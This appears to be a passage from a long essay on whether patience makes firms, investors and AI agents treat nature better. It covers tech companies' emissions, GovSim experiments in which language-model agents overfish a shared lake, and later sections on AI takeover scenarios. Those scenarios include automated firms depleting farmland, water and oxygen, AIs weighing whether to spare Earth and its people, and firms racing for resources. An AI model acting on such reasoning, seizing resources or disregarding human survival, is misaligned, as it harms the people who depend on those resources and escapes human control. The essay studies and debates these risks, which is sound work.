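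Studies of investors also link patience with better environmental performance. *Corporate ESG Profiles and Investor Horizons* (Starks, Venkat and Zhu, 2017) found that long-term investors hold more shares in companies with high environmental and social ratings, though they may only be choosing such companies rather than changing them. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions tended to fall afterwards at companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes. These three firms run index funds, which hold shares for as long as a company stays in the index. They also own parts of nearly every large company, so if one company's pollution damages another, the funds bear part of the loss. The range of companies they own may therefore matter as much as how long they hold the shares.

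### The record of the AI builders

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are rich, plan years ahead and compete fiercely to build data centres. According to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), they account for about two-thirds of the data-centre power capacity of the 15 largest companies that the financial firm Jefferies tracks. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies like these, so part of their footprint appears in those companies' reports.

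All four have made climate pledges. The table gives the emissions of three of them, including those of their suppliers.

| Company | Change in the latest year | Change since the base year | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +18% | +81% since 2019 | halve emissions and reach net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft | +25% | +58% since 2020 | remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 |
| Amazon | +16% | +58% since 2019 | net zero by 2040 |

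Google's electricity use rose by 37 percent in 2025. Brandt (2026), Google's sustainability chief, reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that emissions from the company's own operations still fell by 2 percent, because it bought so much clean power. But its supply-chain emissions rose by 25 percent, partly because its suppliers in Asia rely on grids with little clean electricity. Brandt concedes that Google's climate goals are "getting harder" to reach. These figures come from Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) and ESG Dive.

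Microsoft's total emissions rose from 12.9 million tonnes in the 2020 financial year to 20.3 million in 2025, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) had put the increase since 2020 at only 23.4 percent. Part of the jump reflects a change in accounting. Axios reports that Microsoft's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945 percent in a year, but Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) explains that the company had stopped using certain certificates that let a buyer claim renewable power without adding any to the grid. Based on the grids that supply its buildings, Microsoft's electricity emissions rose by 21 percent. Emissions from making its buildings and equipment rose by 44 percent.

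Amazon emitted 80.9 million tonnes in 2025, up from 69.6 million the year before. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* lists data-centre construction, electricity and delivery fuel among the causes. Semafor's *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* reports that Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue are 38 percent lower than in 2019, although they rose in 2025. Amazon says it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. A group of Amazon employees called a similar claim misleading in 2025, because many of the company's American data centres are in regions that get much of their power from gas, according to The Spokesman-Review.

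Meta aims to lead in AI and to reach net zero across its supply chain in 2030 (Meta, 2025). In a proposal listed in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta*, shareholders have asked the company to explain how it will do both. According to a letter to Meta on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, two of the company's data-centre projects will emit millions of tons of greenhouse gases every year.

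The companies have come closer to their goals on water. Microsoft doubled its water consumption between 2020 and 2025, but in 2025 it paid for projects that restored more water than it withdrew. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says its projects replaced 78 percent of the fresh water it consumed. These totals can hide local shortages, because water restored in one river basin doesn't refill another. Half of the water Microsoft withdrew came from places already under water stress. Microsoft also pledged to protect more land than it uses, and by mid-2025 it had protected 16,266 acres, three-quarters of them in Belize.

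The companies could restore water and protect land without building fewer data centres, but cutting total emissions might have meant building fewer. Their environmental spending does seem to have slowed the damage. Google estimates that its emissions would have been five times as high without its measures, and Microsoft estimates that its own would have been 34 million tonnes instead of 20 million. Both companies have an interest in a high estimate, but even if the figures are right, growth added more emissions than the measures prevented.

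Nobody has measured how patient these companies' executives and shareholders are, so the companies' record doesn't show whether patience helps. Their emissions rose during a race despite their wealth, long plans and public promises. The long plans may even be part of the cause, because a data centre, like the palm plantation in the earlier example, costs money first and earns it later.

### AI models that share a lake

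Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can sustain a shared resource. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. In the fishery, each agent privately decides every month how many tons of fish to catch. The agents then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. A run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the stock falls so low that it collapses.

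The five agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month without shrinking the stock. An agent that does so for twelve months catches 120 tons. If in the first month it instead takes all the fish that the other four leave, it catches 60 tons and ends the fishing. As long as the others hold back too, restraint is worth more at any discount rate up to about 16 percent a month. Even with the steep discounting that Claude and Gemini showed in the Kirby questionnaire, the twelve smaller catches would be worth about 97 tons today, so models with that degree of patience are patient enough to save the lake.

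Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource. Even the best one kept it alive for the whole year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of harvesting. A small mistake is enough to cause a collapse: if one agent takes 15 tons a month while the others take 10, the fish stock falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and is gone in the fourth month.

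Piatti and colleagues also gave each agent a hint describing what would happen if everybody took as much as it planned to take. Many more groups then preserved the resource. The hint added a forecast without changing the agents' goals, which again suggests that the agents had failed to foresee the effects of their catch.

Those results are for models from 2024 and earlier. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), large models sustained the resource with or without the hint, while smaller ones failed without it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also describes work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

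Better reasoning doesn't always help the group. It can help an agent work out how long the lake will last, but also what the agent gains by leaving the restraint to others. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less than other models in public goods games and more often avoided paying to punish cheats. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites further work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by it.

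*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents in GovSim's fishery make their own laws. After each catch, they discussed possible laws, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. A law could fine an agent for taking too much, move fish between agents, or expel a member. The lake could feed all five agents comfortably in one setting, could only just feed them in another, and couldn't support all five in a third. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, but then voted them down. Longer reasoning partly helped, as did a shared reserve that started full.

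The agents in this case could work out which rules would save the group, but they didn't adopt them, so foresight was not the main problem. A group of AI firms might likewise understand how to save a fishery and still fail to agree on limits.

### Has anyone varied the agents' patience?

None of these experiments compares patient agents with impatient ones while keeping everything else the same. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, but an agent that considers the consequences of its actions is a better forecaster. Gabaix and Laibson showed that a better forecaster can look more patient without being more patient.

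Researchers have varied many other things:

- *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the shared pool.
- *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changes the relationships between agents that run on the same model.
- *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussions and the hint, and tells every agent to maximise its harvest over the long run, so all of them have the same horizon.
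- *Draining the Energy Commons* does vary the weight given to later benefits, but only in the calculations against which it compares the agents.

Researchers could easily adapt GovSim to test the effect of patience. They could tell copies of one model to apply different discount rates, from 1 to 30 percent a month, after checking that all the copies predict the fish stock equally well. If only the groups with low rates preserved the lake, patience would be the likely reason. Researchers could also mix patient and impatient agents in one group to see whether the patient ones restrain the rest or just leave them more fish.

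### Patience or something that goes with it

The evidence linking patience to better treatment of the environment is strongest for people. Fehr and Leibbrandt separated patience from cooperativeness, and Epper and colleagues' Danish study shows that patience can predict behaviour even among people with similar incomes and schooling. Still, nobody has made one group of fishers more patient than another and then measured their nets. The company votes came closer to such an experiment, but they changed executives' pay rather than their patience, and the outcome was a rating that didn't directly measure the amount of pollution.

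Most of the subjects also gained from their restraint. The fishers depend on the grounds they spare, efficient water heaters cut their owners' bills, and GovSim's agents benefit from the lake only through their catch. Only the donors in Andre and colleagues' experiment clearly gave something up for others, and they already had some concern for the climate that patience could strengthen, which an AI agent might lack.

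## What would patient AI firms do with nature they have no use for?

People who give money to fight climate change usually care about someone who will have to live with it. An AI firm might care only about its own output, and most of living nature adds nothing to that. The firm needs minerals, energy, a way to get rid of heat, and sites safe from floods and earthquakes. People also need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and mild temperatures.

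Machines can do without most of these extra things, and some of them, such as oxygen and damp, corrode metal. Chips can run at 70 or 80 degrees Celsius, which would kill nearly every plant and animal. Heat may be the most serious conflict, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year and the extra power came from nuclear fusion or from solar panels in space, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 1 degree after 17 years and 10 degrees after 26.

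### Farms, pets and small parks

Hanson's essay *Nature is Doomed* argues that people have left wild nature alone only where they couldn't work out how to use it or the resources it was using. He names one recent exception, which is land that became too expensive to farm as wages rose. His grandparents farmed poor land in Kentucky during the Depression, and it is now forest.

He expects this reprieve to end, because wages rose only while the economy grew faster than the supply of well-trained people could. AI could end it sooner by making labour cheap. Suppose a hectare of poor land yields crops worth $500 a year and takes 20 hours of work. At $30 an hour, the work costs $600, so the owner lets the forest grow back. If a robot does the work for $2 an hour, it costs $40, and the owner clears the forest for a profit of $460 a year.

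Hanson concludes that if competitive growth continues, the only nature left within ten thousand years, and more likely within a few centuries, will be farms, pets and small parks. He means economically small, so a huge stretch of tundra might survive if it held nothing anyone wanted. This fits what governments have done so far. They have formally protected about a sixth of the world's land, but much of that land is high, remote or infertile.

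Ecosystems would last longer where farming depends on them, until somebody learns to make food without farms. AI firms don't need food themselves, so they would have this reason to preserve ecosystems only while they had human customers to feed. Hanson guesses that single-celled life deep underground would survive longest. He doubts that a world government would prevent the loss of ecosystems. His argument doesn't depend on how patient the owners are.

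### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes how automated firms might use up the resources people need to live. His story begins with software that recommends business decisions and soon replaces managers. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. Automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else, forming a network Critch calls a "production web".

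At first people benefit from the firms' very low prices, which also make it hard to prove in court that the firms do any harm. In one version of the story, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are a threat, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

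Oxygen seems the least likely of these to run out, since burning all the world's known fossil fuels would use up only a few percent of it. Farmland and fresh water are more exposed, because solar farms and data centres already compete for them. Critch presents the story as a plausible path but doesn't estimate its likelihood. The story is just as plausible if every firm has a discount rate of zero. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure to produce, as well as giving AI systems better goals.

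### Can machines replace nature?

Economists call forests, fisheries, soils and the atmosphere natural capital, and they disagree about how far made capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace it. In 1974 the economist Robert Solow showed that under certain conditions an economy can keep its consumption constant for ever on a limited stock of a resource. The elasticity of substitution between machines and the resource must be at least 1. If it is exactly 1, machines must also contribute more to output than the resource does. Suppose output is proportional to

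K^0.3 × R^0.1,

where K is the quantity of machines and R is the amount of the resource used each year. If R halves, 26 percent more machines will keep output the same.

The ecological economist Herman Daly objected that human-made and natural capital mostly work together, so more fishing boats are useless without fish. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of capital is below 1, output must eventually fall towards zero as the natural resource runs out, however many machines the economy builds.

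Nature may be easier for AI firms to replace than for people. A firm that loses a forest can build a filtration plant to clean its water. People would have to replace the air, the soil and the climate together, which is much harder. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona that cost well over $100 million. Within sixteen months the oxygen fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent, and the operators had to pump in more. All the pollinating insects died out. Advanced AI could presumably build something better, but firms would do so only if they wanted people to survive or if people could pay.

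### What curiosity would save

A patient agent might keep a species it has no use for because it could learn something from that species later. But it could store much of this information without keeping the species alive. Biologists estimate there are about 9 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex life. If each species' genome takes up a gigabyte, all of them would fit on 300 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A firm that wanted only the genes could sequence every species in a forest and then clear it.

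A gene archive would not preserve the songs that whales learn from one another, or the way a tree exchanges sugar with the fungi around its roots. To study these, the firm would need living samples. Ecologists often assume that the number of species in a habitat is proportional to its area raised to the power of about 0.25. By this rule, a reserve that covers 10 percent of a forest keeps about 56 percent of its species, and one that covers 1 percent keeps about 32 percent. A curious firm might therefore save many species but only a little land and few individual animals.

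The same problem arises with option value. Suppose a firm can earn 100 by clearing a forest, and there is a 1 percent chance that the forest will turn out to be worth 20,000. Keeping it is worth 200 on average, so the firm keeps it. But if an archive costs 5 and would preserve 90 percent of the forest's possible value, clearing the forest and making the archive is worth 100 + 180 − 5 = 275 on average. The firm would then keep the living forest only if the archive lost nearly half of the possible value.

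### What trade would save

People who value nature could pay AI firms to leave it alone, or buy the land themselves. Suppose people receive 1 percent of all income and spend a fifth of it on renting land for nature, while rent on all land makes up 5 percent of income. They could then protect 4 percent of the land by value, and a larger share of the area if they chose cheap land. But this works only if they keep an income and their property stays secure.

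Trade doesn't guarantee them an income. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* discusses the economic law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than the other. Working alone, the faster country needs 26 hours to make 30 of each, and the slower one needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they can have the same amounts for 25 and 45 hours of work.

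Yudkowsky points out that this arithmetic holds only if both sides continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, an AI firm might gain $10 a year by trading with a village and $1,000 a year by covering the village's fields with solar panels. The villagers can refuse to sell if their property is secure, but otherwise the firm gains more by taking the land than by trading.

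### Agents that have enough

An agent might also leave nature alone because it doesn't want anything more. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues that extra material resources bring less and less benefit. In rich countries, using more resources already adds very little to wellbeing. He suggests that old civilizations and advanced AIs may therefore have no reason to colonise whole galaxies, which would explain why we see no sign of them. He also expects evolution to favour cooperation, and expects AIs to become more cooperative as they grow richer, because giving becomes a smaller sacrifice.

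This is the only one of the four reasons that could save most of wild nature, since an agent that had enough would have no reason to convert what was left. But the experiments that Vallstrom cites don't all support him. When one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, people reject unfair offers less often as the sum grows. When the other player can't refuse, just as a wetland can't, people give away a smaller share as the sum grows.

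Competition also works against contented agents. Yudkowsky imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get what it wants.

### The price of sparing the Earth

Over billions of years, an AI civilization would have far more resources than one planet provides. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

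Letting sunlight through to the Earth would take some engineering. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap between them wouldn't naturally stay in line with it. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Because the Sun is much wider than the Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for the whole Sun to shine on us. That gap would take up one part in 73,000 of the sphere of collectors, and collectors further out could catch the light that passed through it but missed the Earth.

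Sparing the Earth might also slow the AIs' expansion. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. They would give up more to preserve the Earth itself, but probably still less than a billionth.

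Simple astronomy supports this figure. A spacecraft that left now at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are currently up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, that limit shrinks by about one light-year per year, measured in today's distances. The reachable volume depends on the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses about 3/16.5 billion of it, or one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion.

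This calculation assumes a perfectly patient agent. For an agent that discounts the future, a month's delay is a much greater loss, because every later benefit also arrives a month late.

| Discount rate per year | Share of the future's value lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 part in 66 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 part in 1.2 million |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 20% | 1 part in 66 |

Patient agents therefore lose far less by sparing the Earth. An agent with a discount rate of 1 percent, which is patient by human standards, would have to care about the Earth about 50 million times as much as a perfectly patient one to accept the delay.

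### Is a low price enough?

Christiano thinks an AI that cared even slightly about people would probably save many of them. In an online debate with Soares, he pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including protecting the environment. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, so he doubts anyone can be confident they won't care at all. The researcher Carl Shulman added that even an AI that didn't care might spare people for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

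Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would need a reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so took few of its resources. Keeping a pile of 41 stones at home would take almost no effort, but hardly anybody does it. Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the $170 billion owned by the businessman Bernard Arnault, who won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it entirely good values.

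Christiano and Soares agree that an AI with no motive to spare the Earth would destroy it. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a motive, and nobody has good evidence on that. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as low-effort and very speculative, gives about an 85 percent chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive. It gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough.

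A commenter on that post objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI might like the Earth but like a galaxy more. The answer depends on how the AI values additional resources. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one to save the Earth. If every galaxy is equally valuable to it, it saves the Earth only if it values the Earth more than a galaxy. If its satisfaction is

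ln(resources) + c,

where it gets c only if the Earth survives, giving up a billionth of its resources costs it a billionth of a unit. It then saves the Earth as long as c is larger than that. Vallstrom's diminishing returns would therefore make slight concern much more effective. The post's author replied that slight concern needn't depend on diminishing returns, since even people who try to do the most good possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

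But concern for people may not protect nature. Eight billion people need about 800 billion watts of food energy, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. According to the post, an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. Concern for nature could also have unwelcome results. Soares says that people who decided to preserve the environment might still redesign it, for example to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI might change far more.

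### When firms race for the nearest material

The estimate of a billionth treats all the AIs as one owner. In a race, a firm that spares the Earth also falls behind its rivals. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, but AI firms will start out on the Earth, so its metals will be their nearest building material and its oceans their nearest coolant.

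Suppose two equal firms double in size every month until they have divided up everything within reach. If one pauses for a month to spare the Earth and the other doesn't, the second becomes twice as large as the first. The first firm's share falls from a half to a third, so it loses a third of everything it would have owned. If both pause, each loses only one part in 66 billion.

A patient firm would be especially unwilling to pause alone, which fits Hanson's view that a long horizon makes rivals matter more. But two patient firms would have a strong reason to pause together if each could check that the other had paused. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists an industrial race without such coordination among the cases where slight concern for people would not save them. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI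 takeover.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

A very patient civilization might want to save most of its energy for later. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggest that advanced aliens may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of computer memory is proportional to the absolute temperature of the surroundings, so at half the temperature the same energy can erase twice as many bits. Empty space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a final temperature 10^30 times lower. A civilization that waited until then could in theory do 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy.

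Such a wait requires extraordinary patience, because a gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years is only about five billionths of a percent a year. A civilization with a higher discount rate would rather start sooner, though it might still wait if it discounted only the time it spent awake. It would also need to have solved its coordination problems, as Sandberg and colleagues assume, so the hypothesis doesn't describe competing firms that would rob a dormant rival.

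Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass as light over its lifetime. A civilization that wanted to save energy would therefore lose little by letting stars shine, provided it could turn any kind of matter into energy. If the loss were large, they write, it would be rational to stop the stars from burning or to enclose them.

The consequence for the Earth is an inference from their argument. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. For a civilization that relied on fusion, the light a star like the Sun gives off would therefore be about a tenth of all the energy it could get from the star. Such a civilization would have good reason to put out the Sun or capture all its light. Either would be conservation for use, and would kill nearly everything on the Earth's surface.

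If the civilization cared about the Earth, it could keep it lit with a small share of its resources. The sunlight that reaches the Earth over five billion years carries as much energy as 3 × 10^17 kilograms of matter contains, which is roughly the mass of an asteroid 60 kilometres across. The civilization would eventually have to manage the Earth's light anyway, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth too hot for most life in about a billion years.

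Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait yet. A civilization with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the temperature difference, use the power to erase memory, and put the waste heat into the colder object instead of empty space. It can continue until both objects are the same temperature, and the number of bits it can erase this way doesn't depend on how cold the rest of the universe is.

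Waiting becomes worthwhile only after the civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Until then, Bennett and colleagues conclude, the universe's cooling gives it another reason to seize as much matter as possible, including otherwise useless matter. If they are right, even a perfectly patient civilization would have a reason to take the Earth early. They suggest one might hope that it would keep a few stars as "a grand public art project", but that would help the Earth only if the Sun were one of them.
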